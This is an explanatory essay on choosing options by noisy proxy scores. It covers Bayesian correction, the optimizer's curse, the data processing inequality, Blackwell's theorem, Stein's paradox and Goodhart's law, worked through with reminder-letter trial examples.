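# Why no estimator can get more out of a noisy proxy than the information it carries

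## Choosing by an imperfect score

A proxy score is a number people use to choose among options when they cannot observe what they care about. Suppose a health service wants more patients to keep their appointments. It writes ten versions of a reminder letter, sends each to a random group of patients, and adopts the version whose group had the highest attendance. The service cares about the attendance a letter would produce if every patient received it. It has only the attendance of a few hundred people in one month, which depends partly on the letter and partly on which patients happened to be in each group.

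Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this a "pick-the-best" experiment. They say nobody can tell from the results whether the winning treatment did well because it is better or because it was lucky. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report the same problem on large online platforms, which use the same experiments to pick treatments and to measure their effects.

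Statisticians have a standard correction for the winning letter's figure, and under the right assumptions it makes the forecast accurate on average. But no calculation can add information beyond what the trial results and the service's earlier knowledge contain, and this limits how good a letter the service can expect to pick.

### The model

Write V for the true value of an option, the quantity the chooser cares about and cannot observe when choosing. In many decisions even the true value is an average over an uncertain future. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, pictures an executive with three months and $50,000 to spend on a study of her options; the true value of an option is the figure she would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The proxy score U is the figure she actually gets. The difference between the two is the noise, X, so that

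U = V + X.

In the basic model, the noise averages zero and is independent of the true value, so a good option is no more likely than a bad one to have a lucky trial. Such a score is unbiased, meaning that if the service could rerun one letter's trial many times, the results would average to that letter's true value.

Finally, the chooser needs a prior, the probability distribution of true values before anyone sees a score. For example, a service that has tried reminder letters before knows that most wordings differ by a point or two and that a gain of twenty points would be extraordinary. Given the prior and a score, the chooser can calculate the posterior mean, E[V|U], which is the expected true value of an option with that score. Bayesian correction replaces each raw score with its posterior mean.

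The arithmetic is simplest when everything is normal. Let true values have mean 0 and variance τ², and let the noise have variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value v after a score u is proportional to the prior density at v times the density of the noise u − v:

exp(−v²/2τ²) × exp(−(u − v)²/2σ²).

Multiplying the two adds their exponents, and the sum is a quadratic in v, so the result is another normal curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where v/τ² = (u − v)/σ². Solving for v gives

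E[V|U] = U · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The fraction, a weight between 0 and 1, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between options. It pulls every score towards the prior mean. If the prior mean is some other number m, the same weight applies to the score's distance from m. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, give a slightly more general version for scores that also share a bias, subtracting the bias before applying the weight.

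The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, imagines a charity evaluator who compares programmes by lives saved per million dollars. True effects have mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and the evaluator's errors have standard deviation 50. The variances are 10,000 and 2,500, so the weight on the estimate is 10,000/12,500 = 0.8. A programme with an estimate of 250 lives has a posterior mean of 0.8 × 250 = 200, which means that, on average, 50 of the estimated 250 lives are due to error. The true effect of this particular programme is still uncertain, with a posterior standard deviation of about 45. If the errors had a standard deviation of 200 instead, the weight would fall to 0.2 and the same estimate would give a posterior mean of 50.

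Two further quantities describe how good a score is as a guide. Accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between proxy score and true value across options. In the normal model ρ² equals the weight, so the accuracy is about 0.89 with the smaller errors and 0.45 with the larger. Mutual information, written I(V;U), measures how much seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits, where one bit is the content of the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. In the normal model

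I(V;U) = ½ log₂(1 + τ²/σ²) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

That comes to 1.16 bits for titotal's evaluator and 0.16 bits for the one with the larger errors. The score reduces the first evaluator's uncertainty about a programme from a standard deviation of 100 to one of 45, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 1.16. No further processing of the score can raise the number of bits, and the proof is short.

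Much of this depends on normal distributions. The formula in which every score keeps the same fraction of its size generally fails when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more frequent than under a normal distribution. A very high score may then be almost entirely noise.

### The optimizer's curse

The correction so far applies to a single score. When we choose among several options, the one with the highest score tends to be worth less than its score, even when every score is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in their paper of the same title.

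Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates each one independently, with normal errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the analyst chose an option before seeing the estimates, its estimate would be too high as often as too low. But if the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate exceeds the true value seven times in eight, because it is below zero only when all three are. The highest of three standard normal draws averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth 0, the expected disappointment (estimate minus true value) is also 0.85, even though each option's estimate is unbiased.

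The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. In the same set-up it is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten, and Muehlhauser quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty. Searching more options is one form of optimisation pressure, a general term for how hard the chooser pushes the score up. In this example more pressure raises only the score, because no option is better than the others.

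The result does not depend on equal options or normal errors. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Then

U_w − V_w ≥ U_w − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The left inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the right one because w scores at least as high as b. The scores are unbiased and b does not depend on them, so the last difference averages zero. The winner's disappointment must therefore average zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this average can be zero only if there is no chance of picking the wrong option.

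Errors cause less disappointment when the options share them. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks an overestimated option. If both options always have the same error, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the chooser is not disappointed on average. Rival plans for one oil field may all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, so assuming independent errors probably overstates the optimizer's curse in many real decisions.

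The size of this selection effect is hard to measure in practice, because organisations seldom learn what the options they rejected would have been worth. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö found an exception in California's highway contracts, where the state usually hires the lowest bidder and later publishes what it paid. A low bid here corresponds to a high score. Across 5,610 contracts between 2000 and 2014, the winning bids came to $24.88 billion and the final payments to $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion. Using their model, they attribute about 67% of the overrun to selection and 24% to bids being low in general, with 9% unexplained.

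Those shares are rough, with 95% intervals of 49% to 82% for selection and 0 to 45% for general bias. The model's estimate of the error in a bid comes from only 131 contracts with a single bidder, where there was nothing to select. The model also assumes that bidders with rivals make the same kind of errors. Still, the study is a good reason not to blame every overrun on optimism or deceit.

### Regression to the mean

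The curse is closely related to regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s when he found that the children of very tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. Whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. The posterior-mean formula gives the exact size of this effect for scores and true values. With a weight of 0.8, options that score 250 are worth 200 on average, and options that score −250 are worth −200.

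Regression to the mean works in both directions and applies to every score, including those of options that nobody adopts. The optimizer's curse appears when someone chooses the option with the top score, where regression runs downwards, and uses that score unadjusted as a forecast. Smith and Winkler's three options are the extreme case because their true values do not vary, so τ² is zero, the weight is zero, and every score regresses all the way to the mean. If the winner were tried again, its result would average 0, whatever it had scored the first time.

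### Two questions about the winner

The option with the highest score may disappoint and still have been the right choice. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) explains that the curse in decision trees is an over-optimistic estimate of what the decision will bring, and does not mean that the decision was bad. How good the forecast is and how good the chosen option is are therefore separate questions.

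Regret measures the second. It is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option chosen. (Some writers use the word for disappointment, which is a different quantity.) Berman and colleagues connect the two with an identity. In the notation above,

U_w − V_w = (U_w − V_b) + (V_b − V_w).

The left side is the winner's disappointment. The last bracket is the regret, which contains no score, so it depends only on which option the chooser took.

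Titotal's evaluator compares thirty programmes. Under the normal model, the highest estimate is about 228 lives on average, but the programme with that estimate is worth about 183. The estimate is therefore about 46 lives too high, which fits titotal's simulation of ten thousand such contests, where the winner's estimate was typically some 50 lives too high. The best of the thirty programmes is worth about 204 lives, so choosing by the highest estimate saves about 22 fewer lives than choosing the best programme would, roughly half the error in the estimate.

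Disappointment and regret can even move in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler also consider three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, with errors as before. Their article gave wrong figures for the disappointment in this case, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction with considerably larger ones, for instance 0.54 instead of 0.22 at Δ = 1. The table compares some of the corrected figures with the average regret, calculated from the same normal model by numerical integration.

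| Gap between options (Δ) | Chance of picking the best | Expected disappointment | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

When the options are identical, the forecast is at its worst, but there is no regret because every option is equally good. (The 0.33 in that row is the chance of picking the option labeled "best".) As the gap widens to 1, the forecast improves but regret grows, because wrong choices now lead to worse outcomes and are still common. Forecast error and regret both fall only when the gap widens further. An evaluator who only compared forecasts with outcomes would rate the first row as the worst of the five decisions, even though it is the only one where the chooser cannot pick a worse option.

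There are four views on how Bayesian correction affects the quality of the choice, as opposed to the forecast. The first is that it doesn't change the choice. The second is that it improves the choice when some options have noisier scores than others. The third is that nobody knows the prior and the noise well enough to compute the ideal correction. The fourth is that, past some point, pushing the score higher makes the outcome worse.

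## Why no calculation can add information to a score

Under all four views, no calculation can add information to a score. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality, and it limits the accuracy of forecasts as well as the quality of choices.

### The data processing inequality

Let T be anything the service computes from the score U. It may be a corrected score, a rounded one, or the output of a procedure that also tosses coins. The calculation must have no other access to the true value V, so that someone who already knows U learns nothing more about V from seeing T. Then

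I(V;T) ≤ I(V;U).

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, which Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, derive from the definition. Mutual information is the average logarithm of a ratio: the probability of V given the observation, divided by the probability of V without it. When there are two observations, the ratio splits into two factors:

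p(v|u,t)/p(v) = [p(v|u)/p(v)] × [p(v|u,t)/p(v|u)].

Taking logarithms and averaging turns the product into a sum. So the information in U and T together is the information in U plus whatever T adds for someone who knows U. The same holds with U and T swapped:

I(V;U,T) = I(V;U) + I(V;T|U)

I(V;U,T) = I(V;T) + I(V;U|T).

The last term in the upper line is zero because T adds no information about V once U is known. The last term in the lower line cannot be negative because mutual information is never negative. Therefore I(V;U) = I(V;T) + I(V;U|T), which is at least I(V;T).

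The term I(V;U|T) is the information about V that the calculation loses. It is zero whenever T determines U. In the normal model, Bayesian correction multiplies every score by the same weight. Anyone who knows the weight can divide it out to recover the raw score, so the corrected score contains exactly as much information about V as the raw one.

Other calculations lose information. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example that fits the letters. Suppose half of all letters work and half are useless. A trial of a letter comes out high, middling or low, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for a working letter and 10%, 30% and 60% for a useless one. A clerk records each result only as a pass or a fail. High results pass, low results fail, and the clerk tosses a coin to decide the middling ones. A working letter then passes 75% of the time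 and a useless one 25%.

The full result contains 0.29 bits about whether the letter works, and the clerk's grade contains 0.19. A high result raises the probability that the letter works from 50% to 86%, but a pass raises it only to 75%. No calculation on the grades can raise it to 86%, because a working letter is six times as likely as a useless one to get a high result but only three times as likely to get a pass, and no mixture of passes and fails has a ratio above three.

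The limit depends on what data the calculation starts with. An attendance rate summarizes individual patient records, which may show, for instance, that the winning letter happened to go to older patients. An analyst who returns to those records may well do better than any correction of the rate could, because she starts with more data.

### Why the highest posterior mean is the best choice

The same limit holds for decisions. Suppose a manager sees only T and has some rule for choosing a letter. A colleague who sees U can compute T, using random numbers if the calculation needs them, and then follow the manager's rule. On average he does exactly as well, so the best rule based on U is at least as good as the best rule based on T.

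It remains to find the best rule. Let D stand for all the scores the chooser has seen, and let p_i(D) be the probability that a rule picks option i after seeing them. For most rules this is 0 or 1, but the proof also covers rules that choose at random. Given D, the expected true value of the chosen option is

Σ p_i(D) · E[V_i|D].

This is a weighted average of the posterior means, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Whatever the scores turn out to be, then, no rule has a higher expected true value than picking the option with the highest posterior mean. Since this holds for every D, it also holds on average over D. The average value of the best available option does not depend on the rule, so picking the highest posterior mean also gives the lowest average regret.

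The proof assumes that the chooser's prior and noise model are correct, because otherwise the calculated posterior means would be wrong. Given that, it holds even when the distributions are not normal, the options are dependent or the scores are biased.

A similar argument covers forecasts. Let g(D) be any forecast of an option's true value and let m = E[V|D] be the posterior mean. Then

E[(V − g)²] = E[(V − m)²] + E[(m − g)²].

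Expanding the square also produces a cross term, 2(V − m)(m − g), but it averages zero because, once D is known, m − g is fixed and V − m averages zero. Any forecast other than the posterior mean therefore has a larger average squared error. Jeon and Van Roy prove a matching result for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. When the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the Bayesian forecast has the lowest expected penalty.

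### Blackwell's theorem

Copying also gives a way to compare two sources of information. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell asked when one experiment is at least as good as another for every possible decision. He used "experiment" to mean any procedure whose results have known probabilities in each possible state of the world, which includes a letter trial.

Experiment A is a garbling of experiment B if someone could produce A's results by adding randomness to B's results, without looking at the world again. The clerk's grades are a garbling of the trial results. In the normal model, a score with noise variance 4 is a garbling of a score with noise variance 1, because adding independent noise of variance 3 to the more accurate score gives it the same distribution as the less accurate one.

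Nobody has a reason to prefer a garbled experiment to the original, because anyone with the original can garble its results themselves. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, which is much harder to prove. If every decision-maker, whatever her prior and payoffs, does at least as well with experiment A as with experiment B, then B is a garbling of A. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

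*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) contains a short proof for the finite case, based on an argument by de Oliveira. Suppose B is not a garbling of A, and let the available actions be announcements of B's possible results. Each rule that someone who sees only A could follow produces a table of how often she makes each announcement in each state. The set of these tables is convex because she can randomize between any two rules. The table of B's own probabilities lies outside the set, since otherwise B would be a garbling of A. A hyperplane (a flat surface) therefore separates that table from the set, and its coefficients can serve as payoffs for each announcement in each state. With those payoffs, someone who sees B and announces it earns more on average than anyone who sees only A can.

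So a garbling that loses information leaves some decision-makers worse off, but not all. If the service only has to guess whether a letter works, it is right 75% of the time with either the full results or the clerk's grades. But suppose adopting a working letter gains 1 and adopting a useless one loses 4, so adoption is worthwhile only when the letter is more than 80% likely to work. With the full results, the service adopts after a high result and gains 0.1 per letter on average. With the grades, no letter is ever more than 75% likely to work, so the service adopts none and gains 0.

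The same comparison can be made without measuring information in bits. QuantEcon includes an equivalent criterion, due to DeGroot, that B is a garbling of A exactly when A leaves no more expected uncertainty than B under every concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy and variance. Pruss (2025) reaches the same comparison by judging experiments on the accuracy of the beliefs they produce, without using payoffs, and traces the mathematics to Blackwell's 1953 paper.

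Many pairs of experiments can't be compared in this way because neither is a garbling of the other. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore describes Blackwell's ranking as a partial order. For such pairs, the source with more bits can be the worse one to have. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, restated here as a medical decision. A patient is healthy with probability 3/8, has disease A with probability 3/8 and has disease B with probability 1/4. The doctor can give either a drug that cures A or a drug that cures B, and can order either a blood test or a scan. Each test has two equally likely results.

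| Result | Healthy | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test negative | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blood test positive | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Scan negative | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Scan positive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The scan contains 0.66 bits about the patient's condition and the blood test only 0.31. Yet the doctor cures a disease in half of all cases with the blood test and in only three-eighths with the scan. The scan is good at finding healthy patients, which doesn't help because neither drug does anything for them. The number of bits therefore limits what a chooser can achieve, but it doesn't determine which of two sources she should prefer, because how useful a bit is depends on the decision.

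### From bits to forecast error

For forecasts in the normal model, the limit takes a simple form. Write I for I(V;U). The average squared error M of any forecast g(U) satisfies

M ≥ τ² · 2^(−2I), where I = ½ log₂(1 + τ²/σ²).

The proof uses differential entropy, h, a measure of how spread out a continuous quantity is. Mutual information is the reduction in it, h(V) − h(V|U). A normal distribution with variance s² has h = ½ log₂(2πe·s²), and Jeon and Van Roy prove that no other distribution with the same mean square has a higher value. Now consider the forecast error, V − g(U). For someone who knows U, the forecast is a fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number does not change the spread, so the error has the same conditional entropy as V. Forgetting U can only raise the entropy. Hence

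h(V|U) ≤ h(V − g(U)) ≤ ½ log₂(2πe·M).

Subtracting from h(V) = ½ log₂(2πe·τ²) gives I ≥ ½ log₂(τ²/M), which rearranges to the bound.

This inequality requires the true values to be normally distributed, but not the noise. If the noise isn't normal, I takes a different value, and even the posterior mean's squared error may stay above the bound. With normal noise, the posterior mean reaches the bound exactly, since its error variance is τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²). Each additional bit divides the lowest possible squared error by four, and so halves the typical error.

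The table gives squared errors as multiples of τ², so a forecaster who ignores the scores and always predicts the prior mean has an error of 1.

| Noise relative to true differences (σ/τ) | Information in bits | Squared error of the raw score | Squared error of the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.66 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 1.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

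Correction improves the forecast, and it helps most where the scores are worst. The bottom row shows titotal's evaluator with the larger errors. Compared with ignoring her estimates, she does four times worse if she takes them at face value and somewhat better if she corrects them.

But correction cannot reduce the error below the values in the last column. When τ = σ, the score contains half a bit of information, and no formula applied to it can bring the error variance below 0.5. The service needs more data to do that. A second independent trial of the same size would raise the total to 0.79 bits and lower the error variance to a third. Reaching one bit would take three trials in total, and reaching two bits would take fifteen.

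The bound applies to an average over the prior, so other forecasts can be more accurate in individual cases. With τ = σ, the raw score is closer to the true value than the posterior mean about 35% of the time. For options whose true value lies more than 1.73 standard deviations from the prior mean, about one in twelve, the raw score is the better forecast on average, because the correction moves their scores too far toward the prior mean. The chooser cannot use this fact without knowing which options these are, and cannot determine that from the scores alone.

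A forecast that ignores the data can still beat one that uses them. *Understanding Stein's paradox* (2021), an explanatory essay, gives the example of always guessing that an unknown mean is 7. If the noise has variance 1, this guess beats the raw observation whenever the true mean is between 6 and 8. So any claim that one forecast is better than another has to specify which true values it covers, either by averaging over a prior or by requiring the forecast to win at every possible value.

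### Stein's paradox

Stein's paradox concerns the stricter requirement, a win at every possible value, and it looks like a way around the limit. Suppose there are D options, each with one score and noise of variance 1, and nobody has a prior. With one or two options, no forecast beats the raw scores at every possible set of true values. With three or more, one does. It multiplies every score by

1 − (D − 2)/(U₁² + … + U_D²),

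or by zero if this number is negative. The result is the James–Stein estimator. Its squared error, summed over the options, is lower on average than that of the raw scores, whatever the true values are. The letters' trials may be entirely separate, and still the forecasts as a whole improve.

The extra information comes from the other options' scores, which all enter the multiplier. Suppose the true values come from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². The correct Bayesian weight is then τ²/(τ² + 1), but a chooser who does not know τ² cannot calculate it. The scores have variance τ² + 1, so she can use the sum of their squares to estimate the weight. The James–Stein multiplier, before any cut-off at zero, averages exactly τ²/(τ² + 1). The other letters' scores show how much letters differ, which is part of what a prior would have supplied.

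Estimating the weight gives a larger error than knowing it. With τ = 1, the average squared error per option is 1 for the raw scores and 0.5 for the posterior mean. For the estimator without the cut-off it is 0.5 + 1/D, which is 0.83 for three options, 0.6 for ten and 0.51 for a hundred. The cut-off lowers these figures a little, but the error never falls below 0.5, which it approaches as the number of options grows. The estimator guarantees an improvement only in the total error, so its forecast for a truly exceptional letter among many ordinary ones may be worse than the raw score.

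*Understanding Stein's paradox* identifies the choice of zero as another source of information. If the service measures each letter's gain over the one it already uses, the scores will be fairly small and the multiplier will shrink them a lot. If it measured from an arbitrary point a thousand units away, the sum of squares would be enormous, the multiplier would be almost 1, and there would be almost no improvement. People who pick a sensible zero have already used some knowledge of where the answers are likely to be.

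Some rules beat even the James–Stein estimator. By a general theorem, any forecasting rule that no other rule beats everywhere must be a Bayesian rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. Trying to improve on the raw score therefore leads back to posterior means.

### Better priors

A chooser can also improve a forecast by improving the prior, without changing the score. Suppose τ = σ = 1, and a colleague finds an archive of earlier trials showing how well each style of letter tends to do. If style accounts for half the variance in true values, knowing the style reduces the prior variance from 1 to ½. The error variance after the new trial is then (½ × 1)/(½ + 1) = 1/3, compared with ½ without the archive.

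By the chain rule, the total information is the 0.5 bits the archive supplies about a letter's true value plus the 0.29 bits the trial adds, or 0.79 bits. A second trial would have given the same total, and in both cases the improvement comes from evidence not in the first score.

Narrowing the prior without such evidence adds no information. If the service merely becomes more confident that all letters are alike, its forecasts change and may well get worse.

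### Calculation that makes information usable

A stronger objection is that calculation alone does sometimes help. Muehlhauser's executive, who has three months to study her options, might have all the relevant documents and still lack the time to work out what follows from them. Another month of analysis could improve her figures without any new documents.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from a more extreme case, a set of intercepted coded messages. By Shannon's measure, the mutual information used so far, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are useless to a reader without that power. Decrypting the messages adds no mutual information, but it lets the reader understand them and act on them.

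Their alternative measure depends on the observer. Let F be the set of forecasting rules the observer is able to use, each of which turns a score into a probability distribution for the true value. Write H_F(V|U) for the lowest average penalty that any rule in F achieves, with the same logarithmic penalty as before, and H_F(V) for the lowest without the score. The usable information is the difference,

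I_F(U→V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V|U).

If F contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If F is smaller, processing the data can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. For example, an encrypted message has about zero usable information for a reader who understands plain English but can't break codes, and decrypting the message increases it. Xu and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when a machine-learning system turns an image's raw pixels into features that a simple rule can use to predict what the image shows.

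The effect can also occur without cryptography. Suppose letters come in three equally common reading levels, scored −1 for too simple, 0 for about right and 1 for too hard, and only the middle kind works. Xu and colleagues show that, for an observer who can only fit straight lines with a fixed spread around them, usable information is proportional to the share of variance the line explains. Both extremes do equally badly here, so the best line is flat and the usable information is zero. Squaring the scores turns both extremes into 1, and a straight line then fits perfectly.

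Usable information is never negative on average, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore the score. It can be negative for a single item, though. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same framework and includes a version of the measure for individual items. A negative value means that the observer would have predicted that item better without the input.

None of this lowers the limit on forecast error. Let t(U) be the result of any calculation, and let H without a subscript be the penalty for an observer who can use every rule. Then

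H_F(V|t(U)) ≥ H(V|t(U)) ≥ H(V|U).

The left inequality holds because a restricted observer cannot do better than an unrestricted one, and the right inequality is the data processing inequality again. Decryption can reduce a reader's uncertainty about V towards H(V|U), but not below it.

How much analysis can improve an estimate before reaching that limit depends on the form of the data. With a pile of coded messages or a year of unread documents, more analysis may keep improving the estimate for a long time. In the basic normal model, once the chooser knows τ and σ, a single multiplication turns the score into the posterior mean, and further analysis can't improve on it.

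## First view: correction changes the forecast and leaves the choice alone

On the first view, the optimizer's curse affects forecasts but not choices. If the health service has tested all its letters equally well, it should adopt the one with the highest score. Bayesian correction will lower the attendance the service expects from that letter, but it won't change which letter ranks first.

This depends on noise being the score's only flaw. Scores fail in other ways too, and people often group all these failures under Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four kinds of failure. In the regressional kind, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its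 noise. In the extremal kind, selection reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the chooser's own intervention breaks the relation, as when a teacher changes students' grades and they stop measuring what the students have learned. In the adversarial kind, other people with different goals break it.

The model U = V + X contains only the regressional kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The tallest candidate may well not be the best player, but if taller candidates are better on average and the team knows nothing else about them, it has no better choice. Likewise, a service whose only problem is noise in the score should take the letter with the highest score. That letter's true value will probably be lower than its score, but every letter with a lower score has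 a lower expected value. To do better, the service would need a score that follows the true value more closely, because reinterpreting the same score can't improve its choice.

### What noise makes unavoidable

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the score is the goal plus normal noise, and a regulator accepts every option that scores above a threshold. They write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", because any inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail.

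They do not discuss Bayesian correction, which affects only part of this divergence. Suppose τ = σ = 1 and the regulator accepts the top 10% of scores. The accepted options score 2.48 on average but are worth 1.24. A regulator who could see true values and accepted the best 10% would get options worth 1.75 on average. The accepted options are therefore worth 1.24 less than their scores and 0.51 less than the best options.

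Correction removes the larger gap, because the posterior means of the accepted options average 1.24, the same as their true values. As *Embedded Agency* notes, using a Bayesian estimate instead of an unbiased one eliminates the predictable disappointment. But the regulator still accepts the same options, so the gap of 0.51 remains. If the regulator accepts only the top 1%, the average score rises to 3.77, the average true value to 1.88, and the value under perfect selection to 2.67. Both gaps widen, but the accepted options are better.

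In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman points out that the estimate for the chosen option is too optimistic but the decision need not be bad. The curse is therefore a fair objection to reporting the winner's score as the expected result, but not to using the scores only to choose.

### Why the ranking stays the same

Suppose the options are independent and all have the same prior and noise distribution. Each option's posterior mean is then the same function of its own score. If that function rises with the score, the option with the highest score also has the highest posterior mean, and by the earlier proof, no rule can do better than picking it.

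In the normal model the function is a straight line with positive slope τ²/(τ² + σ²), so the ranking cannot change. The ranking also stays the same for a prior of any shape if the noise has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave.

To see why, let f be the noise density and compare a score u with a higher score u′. After the score u, the posterior density of a true value v is proportional to the prior density times f(u − v). To get the posterior after u′, multiply this by

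r(v) = f(u′ − v)/f(u − v)

and rescale. The slope of log r(v) is

(log f)′(u − v) − (log f)′(u′ − v).

A concave curve gets no steeper from left to right. Since u − v lies to the left of u′ − v, the difference is never negative, and so r(v) never falls as v rises. The higher score therefore shifts probability towards higher true values. For the means,

E[V|u′] − E[V|u] = Cov(V, r(V)) / E[r(V)],

where the right-hand side uses the posterior after u. A quantity never has a negative covariance with a function that rises with it, so the posterior mean cannot fall.

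A higher score requires a better option or more luck. With log-concave noise, each extra point of luck multiplies the noise's probability density by a factor no larger than the previous point did. Luck therefore never becomes such a likely explanation that a higher score lowers our estimate of the option's true value. With normal noise, the slope of the posterior mean at a score u is exactly Var(V|U = u)/σ², which is positive whenever the score leaves any doubt about the true value.

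Normal, logistic, uniform and Laplace noise are all log-concave. Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides, can produce ties in the posterior mean. For example, if a letter is worth either 0 or 1, all scores above 1 give the same posterior mean, so choosing the highest of them is no better or worse on average than choosing another.

Heavy-tailed noise is not log-concave, and under some priors it can change the ranking, as the fourth view explains. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from the benign picture, in which the proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed", and then questions it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect with normal noise but possibly a strong one with heavier tails.

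The service needs the prior mean, τ and σ to forecast the winner's attendance, but to pick the winner it only needs to know that these are the same for every letter and that the noise is log-concave. The choice also stays the same if the letters share some of their noise. For example, if bad weather lowers attendance by the same amount for every letter, it doesn't change the order of their scores.

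It matters that the noise is equally large for every letter. If some letters had much smaller trials than others, correction would pull their scores further towards the prior mean and could change the order, which is an important point in the second view.

### A hundred letters

Suppose the service tests 100 letters, with τ = σ = 1 and a prior mean of 0. Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, so m(100) is about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages √2 × 2.51, or 3.55. The weight on each score is a half, so the winner's true value averages 1.77. Someone who could see the true values would choose a letter worth 2.51 on average.

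Correction makes the service's forecast accurate by lowering it from 3.55 to 1.77, but it doesn't improve the outcome. With or without correction, the letter the service adopts is worth 1.77 on average, and the average regret is 0.73.

Choosing a less extreme score in response to the curse makes the outcome worse. The letter with the second-highest score is worth about 1.52 on average, and a letter near the middle of the ranking is worth about 0.

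The general formula follows in the same way. The winner's score averages √(τ² + σ²) · m(n). Multiplying by the weight τ²/(τ² + σ²) and using ρ = τ/√(τ² + σ²) gives

average true value of the winner = ρ · τ · m(n).

The best of the n options is worth τ · m(n) on average, so the average regret is (1 − ρ) · τ · m(n). For titotal's thirty programmes, the formula gives the 183 lives mentioned earlier. To raise the winner's expected value, the chooser needs more accurate scores, options that vary more, or more options, and correcting the scores provides none of these.

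The table shows how the example changes with the number of letters.

| Letters tested | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best letter's true value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

Every column rises with the number of letters, but more and more slowly. Regret grows because the best letter improves faster than the winner does. The ratio of the winner's value to the best letter's stays at ρ = 0.71, so the service always gets 71% of what a perfect chooser would get.

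The table also shows that correction can change the decision about how many letters to test. Suppose the service can test 10 letters or 100, and the additional ninety would cost as much as one point of attendance is worth. The winner's raw score rises from 2.18 with 10 letters to 3.55 with 100, a gain of 1.37, so the larger test looks worthwhile. The true gain is 0.68, which doesn't cover the cost. The service would pick the same letter from any given set of results with or without correction, but without it the service would spend too much on testing. The first view is therefore right about choosing among tested letters, but not about every decision that uses the forecast.

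### Corrections in simulated experiments

Berman and colleagues compare practical corrections with this distinction in mind. Their "selective winner's curse" is the winner's disappointment, and their "global winner's curse" is the winner's score minus the true value of the best option. By the identity given earlier, the selective curse minus the global curse is the regret.

In the example with 100 letters, the selective curse averages 1.77 and the global curse 1.04, a difference equal to the regret of 0.73. Subtracting any amount from the winner's score lowers both curses by that amount, so no adjustment can make both zero unless the regret is zero. Correcting the score to 1.77 reduces the selective curse to zero on average, but leaves the score 0.73 below the value of the best letter.

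Berman and colleagues' main simulations have two treatments, with between 20 and 100 people in total divided equally between them. The true gap between the treatments ranges from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes. They simulated 20,000 experiments for each setting and applied a range of corrections to each experiment.

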